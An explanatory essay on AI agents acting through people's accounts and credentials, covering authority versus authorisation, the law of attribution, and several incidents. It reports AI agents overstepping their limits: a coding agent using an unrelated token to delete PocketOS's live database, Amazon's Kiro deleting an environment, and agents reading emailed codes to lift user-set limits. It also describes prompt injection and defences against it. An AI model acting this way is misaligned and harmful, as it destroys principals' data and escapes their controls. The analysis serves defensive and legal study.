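# AI agents that act through a person's or company's accounts and credentials

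## Principals, credentials and legal persons

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a task by taking actions through tools, websites and accounts. The model itself, usually a large language model, only turns text into more text. It can write a travel plan, for example, but a person has to make the bookings. An agent adds a loop around the model. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), describes this loop. The software takes in instructions, fetches any further information they require, processes it with the model (often several times), may take some action, and returns a response. A user can therefore set a goal and leave the steps to the software. In an example from *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong,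 Hua and colleagues, a user wants the afternoon's meetings moved around a dentist's appointment. The agent checks the calendars, writes to the people concerned and proposes new times.

Nearly all of those steps take place inside somebody's account. The calendar service releases the diary only if the request carries the right credential. A credential here is anything a system accepts as proof that a request comes from an account holder, such as a password, a session cookie (the small file that keeps a browser logged in), an API key (a string of characters that lets one program call another), a token, a card number or a signing key. NIST's *Glossary* for its digital identity guidelines defines the term more narrowly, roughly as a record that ties an identity to a password or device under the user's control, but NIST staff use the wide sense when they write for a general audience. An AI agent's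 principal is the person or company whose accounts and credentials it uses and for whom it acts. NIST's blog post *Back to the Future* says that giving an agent one's own logins has "quickly become a common pattern" and treats this as a bad habit.

### Two meanings of "agent"

Computer scientists and lawyers used the word "agent" long before anyone sold AI agents, and they mean different things by it. In computer science, an agent perceives its surroundings and acts on them. The standard textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, defines a rational agent as one that selects the action with the best expected score on its performance measure, given everything it has perceived so far and any built-in knowledge. A chess program can fit this definition. A programmer supplies its objective, and the definition does not require the program to consent.

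In law, agency is a relationship that arises when two persons agree, in words or by conduct, that one (the agent) will act for the other (the principal) and under the principal's control. The relationship is fiduciary, meaning the agent must put the principal's interests ahead of its own. The usual American statement of these rules is in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006). The Restatement is a private summary of judge-made law that courts and legislatures widely treat as authoritative.

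Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, argue that computer scientists and lawyers want agents for different purposes. Computer scientists see an agent as a tool that adds to its user's capacity, while lawyers see it as an extension of the principal's legal personality. When an authorised agent makes a contract in the principal's name, the contract is the principal's. Computer scientists have mostly asked whether a program does what its programmer or user wanted, which involves two parties. Agency law also covers the third party who deals with the agent and needs to know that a principal exists and who it is.

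Human agents and AI agents also differ in how they can be disciplined. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of a human agent who is allowed to spend $100, spends $150, and can end up owing the extra $50. That money can't be collected from a program. Cheong and colleagues capitalize "Agent" when they mean an agent in the legal sense, to distinguish it from an AI agent. The ordinary term "AI agent" comes from computer science and implies no legal status.

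The terminology is also still changing. NCCoE, the NIST cybersecurity centre that issued the draft by Booth and colleagues, now uses "SI agents" (for Super Intelligence) on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, with almost the same definition as before.

### What a non-person cannot do

A legal person is a human being or an entity, such as a company, that the law allows to hold rights, duties and property. *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, a student note by Powell from Duke's law school, gives the Restatement's list of persons as individuals, governmental bodies, and organisations or other entities with the "legal capacity to possess rights and incur obligations". A company gets that capacity from the law under which its founders set it up. A computer program is not on the list. The Restatement's commentary treats a program as an instrument of whoever uses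 it, much like an animal or inanimate object, and concludes that it can be neither a principal nor an agent. The commentary qualifies this with the words "at present", and Powell argues that the law should change.

Because an AI agent is not a legal person, it cannot own property, and whatever it buys belongs to someone else or to nobody. It cannot be a party to a contract, because a party has to be able to owe something. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier version of the paper by Cheong and colleagues, states that AI agents "cannot form agreements, hold property, or forfeit licenses". A program also cannot sue or be sued, a point that Powell takes from a 2000 article by Joseph Sommer on which the Restatement relied. A program cannot hold a bank account for the same reason that it cannot be a party to a contract. An account is the bank's promise to pay the balance to its customer, and a program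 cannot be owed money.

A company can own property and owe debts in its own name, but it needs people or machines to act for it, whether to type a password or visit a bank. An AI agent can type the password itself but cannot own or owe anything.

### Maria's firm

Maria owns a six-person firm. She gives an AI agent her work mailbox, a cloud API key, a company card with a $5,000 monthly limit, and her e-signature account, which puts her signature on electronic documents. (If the firm is a company, then strictly the company is the principal for most purposes and Maria acts on its behalf, but for most of what happens to her the difference does not matter.)

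Without these credentials the agent could do little more than read public web pages and draft text. With the mailbox it can read the firm's correspondence, write to customers and suppliers from Maria's address, and sign up for the many online services that confirm new users by email. The API key lets it rent servers and run programs on them at the firm's expense. With the card it can buy software, advertising or stock, up to the card's limit. The e-signature account lets it sign suppliers' contracts in Maria's name. With all four, the agent can ask for quotes, choose a supplier, sign the supplier's terms, pay the deposit and install the purchased software on a rented server in one afternoon, without anyone at the firm taking part. The supplier, who has a signed contract and a deposit, starts work. Cheong and colleagues have this kind of case in mind when they write that AI agents create commitments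 and lead outsiders to rely on them. Yet the agent never owned the deposit and is not a party to the contract. It has only borrowed authority, the power to act that comes solely from using a principal's credentials.

The phrase is convenient and slightly misleading, since the agent may have borrowed more than Maria meant to lend.

### Authentication, authorisation and authority

Whenever the agent uses one of Maria's accounts, three questions arise that people often confuse: who is this, what will the system let them do, and what has the principal allowed?

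Authentication establishes who is using an account only indirectly. In NIST's definition, a claimant proves "possession and control" of something bound to an account, such as a password or a security device, to demonstrate that they are the account's holder. The system checks possession, so the check succeeds when the agent enters Maria's password. The inference that the possessor is the account holder is sound only as long as people keep their credentials to themselves.

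Authorisation is the system's decision to grant or refuse access, usually made by automatically comparing the request with settings that someone entered earlier. For example, a card issuer's computer compares a purchase with the monthly limit, and a cloud provider's computer checks which services a key may reach.

An agent's authority comes from its principal, and no computer needs to have a record of it. The American Law Institute defines a human agent's actual authority by what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has said or done. A test of reasonable belief does not apply neatly to software, but we can still ask what Maria, the principal, has actually allowed, explicitly or by implication.

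An agent's implied authority can extend well beyond the words of the principal's instructions. Desai and Riedl imagine an employer who tells an assistant at 3 p.m. to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by 9 a.m. the next day, then picks up the phone. The assistant sends it by courier for $150, although the post would have cost $75. The assistant probably had the authority to do so, because the employer had stressed the urgency and left the method open.

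An agent's authority can also be much narrower than the limits the systems enforce. Suppose Maria has told her agent to buy nothing over $200 without asking her, and it orders $3,000 worth of software anyway. Authentication succeeds because the card details are correct, and the issuer authorises the payment because it is below the $5,000 limit. The agent had no authority to make the purchase, but the issuer could not tell, because Maria gave her rule to the agent, not the issuer. She could partly fix this by asking the issuer to cap each purchase at $200. An instruction to avoid suppliers who have let the firm down before would be harder to turn into a card setting.

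Authority and authorisation also end separately. Maria can withdraw a human bookkeeper's authority by telling him. Under the Restatement's rules, the withdrawal takes effect once he has notice of it, but his password still works until somebody disables it.

The credential is still relevant to authority, because handing over a login is conduct, one of the ways a principal shows what she wants. A person who gives an agent her e-signature account presumably wants it to sign something, but the login does not show how much. Specialists in access control are aware of this gap. Booth and colleagues discuss identification, authentication and authorisation under separate headings, and under authorisation they ask readers, as an open question, how an agent might prove its authority to perform a specific action. The centre is still inviting comments.

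### Practical power and legal power

The word "power" also has a practical and a legal sense. Practical power is whatever a system will do for anyone who presents the credential. Legal power is the ability to change legal relations, for example by making a contract or transferring property. In ordinary life the same person usually has both. Someone who can log in to a firm's bank account, for example, is usually entitled to spend its money.

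A stolen credential gives a thief technical power but not legal power. The usual long-lived API keys "do not prove identity", according to NIST, so any person or program holding one can use it, and owners often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. Someone who finds Maria's key in a log can start servers on her account and, if the key allows it, copy the firm's files and then delete the originals. The cloud provider's computers will carry out every command, but the thief still has no right to the files and could not give a buyer any right to them.

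Maria can also be in the opposite position if she forgets her online banking password and loses the phone that receives the codes. The bank still owes the firm its balance, and she can still commit the firm to pay a supplier by signing a paper contract. But she cannot send money through the website until she has completed "account recovery", which the NIST glossary describes as the ability to "regain ownership" of an account. The firm's legal claim to its money never lapsed, so the "ownership" Maria regains is the practical power to move it.

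An AI agent with working credentials can, in practice, do whatever those credentials allow. Whether its acts also change Maria's legal position depends on attribution, the legal step of treating an act done by software as the act of a person or company. The agent has no legal position of its own, so its acts can have legal effect only through her or her firm.

Software that can hold no property or account must act through someone who can. That person can set limits, change a password, and face the supplier or the court afterwards, so the dependence may serve as a safeguard. But the issuer checks the $3,000 order in the same way whether Maria is at her desk, on holiday, or no longer reading the agent's reports. Does an AI agent's need for a person's authority still limit it when that person is not watching?

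## What the holder of a credential can do

An online service cannot see the person or program that sent a request, so it decides what to do mostly from the request itself. Maria's agent can make requests with a session cookie, an API key, an OAuth token or an e-signature account. Each of these requires a person only at the start, if at all.

### Four requests

Suppose an agent working in Maria's browser opens a message in her mailbox. Maria logged in that morning with her password and a code from her phone, and the mail server gave the browser a session cookie, which the browser attaches to every later request. The server uses the cookie to find Maria's session, then checks that the session has not expired and that her account may read the message, but it does not check whether Maria or the agent made the request. Some services also compare the device and network address with earlier ones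 and ask for a new login if they look wrong, but an agent in Maria's browser uses her device and address.

An API key does not need a login at all. The agent asks the cloud provider to start a server and includes the key in the request. The provider's computer finds the account that the key belongs to, confirms that nobody has cancelled the key, and checks that its permissions include starting servers. It does not check which program sent the request or what the server is for. The hosting company Railway has an interface of this kind. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on the company's blog, sums it up as "you authenticate, you call a mutation, the mutation runs". (A mutation is a command that changes something, as opposed to one that only reads.)

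OAuth is a standard that lets an account holder give an app limited access without giving it a password. In the process described in *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026), the account holder logs in and consents, and an authorisation server issues a token that records the consent, its scope (what the app may do) and its duration. The app then presents the token to the server that holds the data. Maria might click "Allow" on a screen that lists "view and edit your calendar", and her agent would present the resulting token whenever it moves a meeting. The calendar server checks that the token is genuine and current, that its scope covers editing, and that Maria herself may edit this calendar. It does not check whether she wanted the meeting moved. The token's contents also stay fixed after issue, so even if she only wanted help with one dentist's appointment, the agent can still edit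 her calendar next week unless the token has expired or she has revoked it.

The agent uses Maria's e-signature account to open a supplier's contract and click the button to sign. The service checks that the supplier addressed the contract to Maria and that the session belongs to her account, and it may also send her a code by email or text. It then puts her name on the document, seals the file so that later changes can be detected, and logs the time, the account and the network address. The log will list Maria as the signer, although the service does not check whether she read the contract or clicked the button herself.

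Possession of a credential is usually enough because the server has little other evidence of who is sending a request. If Maria and her agent send the same request with the same credential, the server receives the same data. Companies can require more proof, and for some actions they do, but a lot of legitimate business depends on programs that log in with nobody present. Railway's customers, for instance, use tokens in scripts that automatically publish new versions of their software, and a test for a human being would stop those scripts too. Manufacturers can lock a key inside a chip so that a thief cannot copy it to another computer, but an agent already running on Maria's computer can still use the key there.

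### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

Maria asks her agent when a delivery is due. The agent only has to find one email to answer, but its access also lets it empty the mailbox, rent servers, spend $5,000 and sign a lease. Security engineers call this ambient authority, meaning that all of the account's permissions are available for every task, including those the task doesn't require.

A human bookkeeper with the same logins would have ambient authority too. Firms accept this partly because a bookkeeper who gets a stranger's email asking for the customer list will usually recognise that the stranger isn't the boss. A language model receives Maria's instructions and the stranger's email as text in the same input, and it may follow an instruction in the email as if Maria had written it. Planting such an instruction is called prompt injection.

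The problem is older than language models. A program is called a confused deputy when someone induces it to use its valid permissions on their behalf. In the textbook example, a compiler (a program that translates code) had permission to write to its owner's billing file. A user without that permission named the billing file as the place to save some output, and the compiler overwrote the bills. An email that gets Maria's agent to forward her customer correspondence works the same way. The sender has none of her credentials, but the mail server receives a valid request from her account.

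Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, classify prompt injection as a form of the confused deputy problem, in which outside content uses the user's authority. They argue that holding a credential is not enough, and that each service should also check that the right person authorised this action, within the intended scope and in the current context. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, also treats the problem as one of permissions more than of the model being fooled, and points out that an agent that cannot send messages to outsiders cannot leak documents to them, whatever text it reads. That restriction is of limited use to Maria, who gave her agent the mailbox so that it could write to suppliers.

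### The mailbox

Access to a mailbox can give access to other accounts, because other services use email to verify identity. If Maria forgets the password for the firm's website, she can have the web host email her a link to set a new one. An agent with access to her mailbox can do the same for an account she never gave it, as long as the account is registered to that address and the host requires no other proof of identity.

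Services also email codes to confirm risky steps, such as raising a spending limit. This check works only if the agent cannot read the code. If Maria has given the agent access to her mailbox, it can request the change and then confirm it.

Circle, which provides digital-dollar wallets for AI agents, emails a one-time password to anyone who logs in. Any person or program that can read the inbox can use that password to get into the wallet and do anything there, including change the spending rules meant to restrain the agent. Circle therefore warns customers never to give an agent unrestricted access to their email, and tells them to enter the password themselves. But it also offers a version of the login for scripts and AI agents that takes the password as part of a typed command, and the command doesn't show who read the password in the inbox.

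Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026), in *I-HITL*, found that AI agents with access to a user's email will often fetch verification codes from it and use them to lift a limit that only the user should be able to change.

A code sent to Maria's phone is safer only if her text messages do not also appear on the computer the agent uses and she does not give the agent the code if it asks. The company that sends the code cannot check either condition.

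### PocketOS

On 24 April 2026 an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The founder, Crane, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, on X the next day. PocketOS kept its data with Railway, and Abdelwahab gave Railway's side in a blog post.

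Descriptions of the incident agree on the central event. Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, found a Railway API token on a PocketOS computer and used it to send Railway a single command to delete a volume, which is a virtual disk. The token was valid and gave access to everything in the account, so Railway's computers carried out the command at once.

How the agent got to that point rests on Crane's account alone. He writes that it was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it came across a credential that did not match. It set out to fix this by deleting a volume and went looking for a token that would let it. The token it found was in a file unrelated to the task, and PocketOS had created it only to add and remove web domains. The deletion, he writes, took nine seconds. (Abdelwahab also describes the agent as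 trying to fix something unrelated, but Railway presumably learned that from PocketOS.)

The agent's "confession" also comes only from Crane. When he asked why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had violated every principle it was given. I would not put much weight on

 this, since a language model that is asked for its reasons writes a plausible answer, which need not match what produced the action. The rule it quoted was also about destructive commands in git, a program for tracking versions of code, and the deletion did not go through git. Crane's own conclusion does not depend on the confession. He argues that written rules given to a model are only advice, and that enforcement has to happen in the provider's interface and its token system.

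Railway had no such enforcement at the point where the agent made its request. A person who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the API had no confirmation step or delay. The API normally worked this way, although according to Crane, Railway's chief executive responded that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". In the Railway support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), about a volume that another customer lost on 13 April, an employee explains that deletion through the API is immediate and permanent, and quotes a warning to that effect from the documentation.

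The two sides disagree about the token. Crane writes that Railway does not let customers limit what a token can do, so each one is in effect all-powerful. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, limited to one workspace, one project, or one environment within a project. He concedes that Railway did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest path produced a token with more access than the work required. Both may be partly right, because the workspace and project tokens he describes restrict where a program may act, but he mentions no restriction on which commands it may give there. A token for the live project might still have been able to delete that project's data, even if PocketOS only wanted it for changing domains.

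On Saturday morning people arrived to collect their rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of them. Railway's ordinary backups seemed to have been deleted with the volume, and the newest copy that PocketOS could recover was three months old. Crane restored it and spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. He wrote that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest. Railway eventually did recover it, and Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported on 30 April that both companies had confirmed this. According to Abdelwahab, the command had made the backups look unavailable, and Railway also keeps separate copies offsite in case of disasters.

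Railway then changed the API so that deletions made through it can also be undone for 48 hours, and announced the change on 1 May in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026). This would have let Crane undo the deletion, but it would help less if an owner did not check the account for three days.

The agent could delete the volume but, according to Crane, had no authority to do so. Nobody had planted an instruction, so this was not a confused deputy case. Ambient authority was enough to allow the deletion, even though PocketOS had never lent the agent this token, which raises a separate problem.

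### An engineer's permissions at Amazon

An agent can also start out with a person's permissions. In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, let the company's AI coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers used. Four people told the Financial Times that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour interruption. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's report. AWS reportedly treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer who ran them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers also did not need the second person's approval that AWS normally required.

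Amazon disputed the story. It blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said that the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions. It argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action, and called the newspaper's claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer was using "a role with broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts.

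The two accounts hardly differ on how the deletion was possible. The engineer's role permitted more than it should have, and Kiro could use it. Amazon is right that a person could have done the same damage with the same role, but it did not address in its reply whether a person would have chosen to. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, but The Stack pointed out that the company did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents.

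### Impersonation and recorded delegation

After an incident like these, an investigator would want to know whether a person or a program gave the command. The service's records may not show this if the agent used the person's own credential. When Maria's agent uses her cookie, password or e-signature account, for example, the records show only Maria. Specialists in access control call this use of a credential impersonation, though the term doesn't imply deceit here.

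Impersonation and shared credentials seem to be common. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures from another publication showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys and the rest let them inherit human credentials. Ibrahim and Li argue that agents should never impersonate users. Aaron Rose of the security company Check Point, quoted in ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe*, wants every agent to have its own account, with minimal permissions and its own audit trail.

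Recorded delegation names both the person and the agent in the credential. OAuth supports this through token exchange. The agent's software sends the authorisation server one token that represents Maria and another that represents the agent. The server checks them and issues a new token with Maria as its subject and an "act" claim (a labelled statement inside the token) that names the agent as the actor. The calendar service can then record that the agent moved the meeting on Maria's behalf. If the agent delegates part of the job to a sub-agent, another exchange can nest one "act" claim inside another, so that the token lists the whole chain. As Muruaga notes, a "may_act" claim can restrict who may act for whom.

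Maria gets a record that separates her actions from the agent's, and she can cut off the agent without changing her own password. The new token can also have fewer permissions than she does, such as access to her calendar but not her mail. At PocketOS, narrower permissions would have mattered more than the agent's name, because a token that named the agent but still covered the whole account would have improved Railway's record of the deletion without preventing it.

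Even a narrow token does not usually record what the access is for. Permission to edit a calendar covers every meeting in it, even if the task concerns only a dentist's appointment. Knowing which agent is acting is also not enough to predict what it will do because, as Otsuka and colleagues point out, the same model can respond differently to the same input. Muruaga proposes that whoever starts a session should declare in advance which resources and actions the task involves, and that a program outside the model should refuse everything else. To test this independently of the model's judgement, Muruaga inserted the attacker's command directly after the agent's first legitimate step. The declaration reduced the rate of destructive actions from 38.6% to 4.0%. It cannot prevent harmful actions that fit the declared task.

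Another approach is to keep the credential away from the agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) covers a design in which a separate program holds the credential, the user approves a description of a single operation, and the program carries out only that operation. Signed payment mandates apply a similar idea to purchases. Such a system ties permission to a particular act, but the user has to be there to approve it.

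Permissions can also be harmful in combination. If Maria's agent has a token that lets it read customer files and send email, the token does not stop it from emailing the files to a stranger. Muruaga's program tracks what the agent has already done in the session and refuses prohibited combinations. On AgentDojo, a set of agent tasks with planted attacks, it reduced the rate of data theft from between 75 and 100% to zero. The agents also did worse at their assigned tasks, by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another. The program blocks only combinations that someone has thought to prohibit, and Maria would have to prohibit emailing some files while still allowing the agent to send customers their invoices.

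Chains of sub-agents are even harder to control. Nested "act" claims record who passed the job to whom, but they do not ensure that each sub-agent gets less power than the one before it. Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for verifying such a chain over several steps. Some systems in Zhou and Zhang's survey use tokens that let each holder add restrictions but let nobody remove them. This stops permissions from growing along the chain, but a budget shared by several sub-agents also needs a running total. Withdrawing permission is also difficult, because a sub-agent can keep working after the agent that gave it the job has changed its plan. Maria could tell her agent to cancel an order, and a sub-agent could still place it.

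## How the law attributes an AI agent's acts to a person or company

When Maria's AI agent accepts a supplier's contract through her account, the log may list Maria as the signer, but that is only evidence. The agent cannot be a party to the contract, so Maria or her firm owes the supplier something only if there is a legal reason to treat the agent's click as hers.

Lawyers attribute an AI agent's acts to its user, whether a person or a company, in two ways. The tool approach treats the agent as an instrument like a pen, so whatever the user does with it is the user's own act. The agency approach treats the agent like an employee with power to sign for the firm, and courts borrow the rules they developed for such people. The two approaches usually give the same result for an ordinary purchase, but they can differ on what the user knew, what duties the software owed the user, and which terms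 bind the user.

### The tool route

In the 1990s, American lawmakers chose to treat automated systems as tools, with online shops and automatic ordering systems in mind. The main text is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), a model law for states to enact, which the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws issued in 1999. Every state except New York has enacted it, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a guide by the law firm Proskauer. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*, for instance, follows UETA's rule on automated contracts almost word for word.

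UETA removes obstacles to electronic deals, such as old requirements for paper and ink, and leaves most other contract questions to existing law, including when a mistake undoes a deal. It uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts or responds without an individual's review, but the drafters did not mean "agent" in the legal sense. Their commentary describes such a program as a tool with no will of its own, and whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results.

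Under Section 9, an electronic record or signature is attributable to a person "if it was the act of the person". The commentary illustrates this with three purchase orders that are all attributable to the buyer: she types her name in an emailed order, her employee types it for her with authority, or her computer, which she has programmed to reorder stock when it runs low, sends an order with her name on it. The drafters concede that the rule may seem obvious, but they wanted to make sure that nobody could attribute an order to the machine.

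Under Section 14, two programs can make a contract between their users "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what the programs did or the terms they reached. A program and a human being can also make a contract. A contract requires an intention to be bound, which the drafters say "flows from the programing and use of the machine", so nobody has to intend the particular contract. Similarly, a person who installs a vending machine intends to sell to whoever puts in the money, without forming a new intention for each sale.

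This answer suits a vending machine better than Maria's agent. The owner of a reordering program has chosen the goods, the quantity and the trigger, whereas Maria may have chosen only a goal. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws anticipated this difficulty in its commentary, acknowledging that programs might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and that courts might then interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly. It did not explain what difference that should make to the user.

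The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, in the U.S. Code's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce* chapter, bars anyone from denying a contract legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, provided that the law attributes what the program did to the party being held to the contract. The Act does not settle when an agent's action is attributable to someone, which is mostly a matter of state law.

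The most recent text is the *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (UNCITRAL, 2025). The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted it in July 2024 and published it with a guide for legislators in 2025. The model law has no force until a country enacts it. It expressly covers systems that work in a "non-deterministic manner", meaning that the same input can produce different results, as it often does with language models.

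Under Article 7, if the parties to a contract have agreed on a procedure for attribution, that procedure governs between them. Otherwise the action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". Maria uses her agent to buy supplies, so the purchase is presumably attributed to her rather than to the company that sells the agent, even if the agent runs on that company's servers. She cannot avoid attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected.

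The other side cannot always enforce a deal, even when the law attributes the agent's act to the person using it. Under Article 8, which countries may leave out, the supplier cannot rely on an act of Maria's system if she could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew or should have known that she did not expect it. Suppose her agent orders 48,000 boxes instead of 480. A supplier who has sold her 480 boxes every quarter for years ought to suspect an error, but one who has never dealt with her may have no reason to, and could then hold her to the order, subject to the ordinary law of mistake.

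Businesses can also try to settle these matters in advance. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a draft set of standard terms for this purpose, which the European Law Institute has not yet approved.

### The agency route

Software does not meet the Restatement's definition of agency, which requires an agent to be a person who "manifests assent or otherwise consents" to act for the principal. An AI agent that replies "Happy to help" when a user gives it a job does not come under any duty by saying so.

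A court could still borrow from agency law without holding that the program is an agent. It could ask what the result would have been if Maria had sent a human buyer, and then decide whether there was any good reason for a different result. This approach is attractive because agency law has long dealt with people who receive a goal and choose the means. The law of tools offers little guidance on this, since ordinary tools don't make such choices.

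*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) collects earlier arguments for comparing AI agents to human agents. John Fischer proposed in 1997 that when a principal uses a computer as it would use a human agent, the law should treat the two alike. Matthew Scherer pointed out in 2018 that agency law already assumes that agents have intelligence and discretion, and even that they sometimes disobey instructions.

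### Whose knowledge counts

Suppose the supplier emails to say that the quoted price does not include delivery, and Maria's AI agent processes the email and signs before she sees it. If a human buyer had read the email, agency law would generally treat his knowledge as Maria's because it concerned the work she had given him. But if the law treats the AI agent as a tool, the agent has no knowledge to attribute to Maria, so she did not know about the delivery charge.

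This difference may not matter much in practice, because UETA treats an email as received once it reaches the system Maria uses for such messages, even if no one is aware of it. The drafters compare this to a notice that arrives by post and is never read. But some rules of contract law depend on what a party actually knew, and Maria can receive an email under UETA without knowing about it.

Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled on *Quoine v B2C2* in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it through a program that worked without human involvement. In April 2017, after an oversight by Quoine, the exchange stopped receiving prices from other markets and ran short of offers. To close out the positions of some customers who had traded with borrowed money, the exchange's software bought ether for them at the only prices available. These were B2C2's fallback prices of about 10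 bitcoin per ether, roughly 250 times the market rate. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the trades were void because the buyers had been mistaken about the price and B2C2 had known it. No one at B2C2 had been watching the trades, so the majority asked what the programmer knew or believed when he wrote the program and up to the time of the trades. He had chosen the fallback price to protect B2C2 if market data failed, not to exploit someone else's mistake, so the defence failed. The court held Quoine liable for breach of contract, with damages still to be assessed, but rejected B2C2's separate claim that Quoine had held the bitcoin on trust.

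Lord Mance, an English judge sitting on the court, dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. In his view, such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

The majority's approach depends on the kind of program. B2C2's was deterministic, so it always gave the same output for the same input, and its programmer had chosen the price himself. With Maria's agent, it is not clear who the programmer would be. The engineers who trained the model had never heard of her supplier, and Maria wrote only one sentence about what she wanted. Suppose a supplier offers her a $4,800 machine for $48 through an obvious typing error, and the agent accepts. A human buyer would have noticed the error, and the supplier could probably have escaped the contract. If the court considers only whether a human knew of the error,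 Maria might keep the machine because no person was monitoring the purchase.

Applying agency law avoids this result by treating what the agent noticed as known to Maria, but a court would then have to decide what it means for a language model to notice something. Sometimes the agent's log would help. If it contains the sentence "this price looks like a typo, so order quickly", a judge may be able to decide the case without a general definition of machine knowledge.

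Under section 10 of UETA, an individual who makes an error in dealing with someone else's electronic agent can undo the deal if the program gave no chance to correct the error. The individual must promptly report the error, return or destroy what they received as instructed, and not have benefited from it. The program's user does not get this right, so if Maria's agent makes the error, she has to rely on any checking procedure the parties agreed on or on the general law of mistake.

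### Loyalty and unreviewed terms

A human who buys for Maria owes her loyalty. If he secretly takes a commission from a supplier, she can generally claim the money from him, and she may also be able to get out of the contract. An AI agent can't take a commission for itself, but the company that sells it could design it to prefer suppliers who pay the company. If the law treats the agent as a tool, the program owes Maria nothing, and she would have to find a claim against the vendor, perhaps under its terms of service.

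Desai and Riedl find that computer scientists' work on value alignment (getting software to do what people want) has neglected loyalty and conflicts of interest. They want developers to build agency law's rules on both into AI agents. This might give Maria a better agent, but it would not give her a legal claim. They call the proposal "soft law", meaning expectations that governments do not directly enforce.

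The two routes also treat unreviewed terms differently. Suppose a clause on page nine of the supplier's contract renews it for three years unless Maria cancels in time. On the tool route, she is treated much like someone who signed without reading. Section 14 covers terms that no individual reviewed, although she keeps the usual defences, such as unconscionability. On the agency route, a court would also ask whether a buyer in the agent's position had real or apparent authority to accept the term. Such a buyer probably has authority to accept a renewal clause, but probably not a clause that pledges Maria's house as security. The tool route has no equivalent test, which is a problem for a user whose agent has exceeded its instructions.

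A company's software can also make statements that nobody at the company has reviewed. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a 2024 decision of the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal, a customer whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket at once and claim the discount within 90 days. The chatbot's answer linked to another page of the website, which ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada refused to pay.

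Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. As Desai and Riedl recount, the tribunal took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected that idea. It held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

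Although the decision is well known, it comes from a small-claims tribunal whose rulings do not bind other courts, and it concerns negligence, not contract. The chatbot gave wrong information but did not sign or buy anything. The decision also does not establish how the chatbot worked. Desai and Riedl note that many chatbots only match keywords to prepared answers, and these can mislead customers too. Still, Air Canada's argument shows how a company might use the word "agent" to distance itself from its own software.

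Some companies accept the consequences of their AI tools' errors without arguing. Desai and Riedl cite a New York Times report on a business owner whose AI tools quoted customers the wrong prices. He honoured the quotes and kept testing the software to prevent further errors.

### Maria's $48,000 contract

Maria tells her agent to find a packaging supplier for the coming year and sign the best offer under $50,000. That evening, a salesman sends a contract for twelve monthly deliveries at $4,000 each, already signed by his company. At 2:10 a.m., while Maria is asleep, the agent signs it through her e-signature account, and the service emails a completed copy to both sides. The agent followed its instructions, so the only question is whether its act counts as hers. Suppose the parties are in a state that has enacted UETA.

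**Formation.** The salesman's document is an offer, and the signature accepts it. It does not matter that Maria was asleep, because a court generally judges agreement by what the parties' words and conduct would mean to a reasonable person, not by their private thoughts. Under section 14 of UETA, her program can form a contract with a human. UETA applies only if both sides have agreed to deal electronically, but a court can infer that agreement from the circumstances, and here both used an e-signature service.

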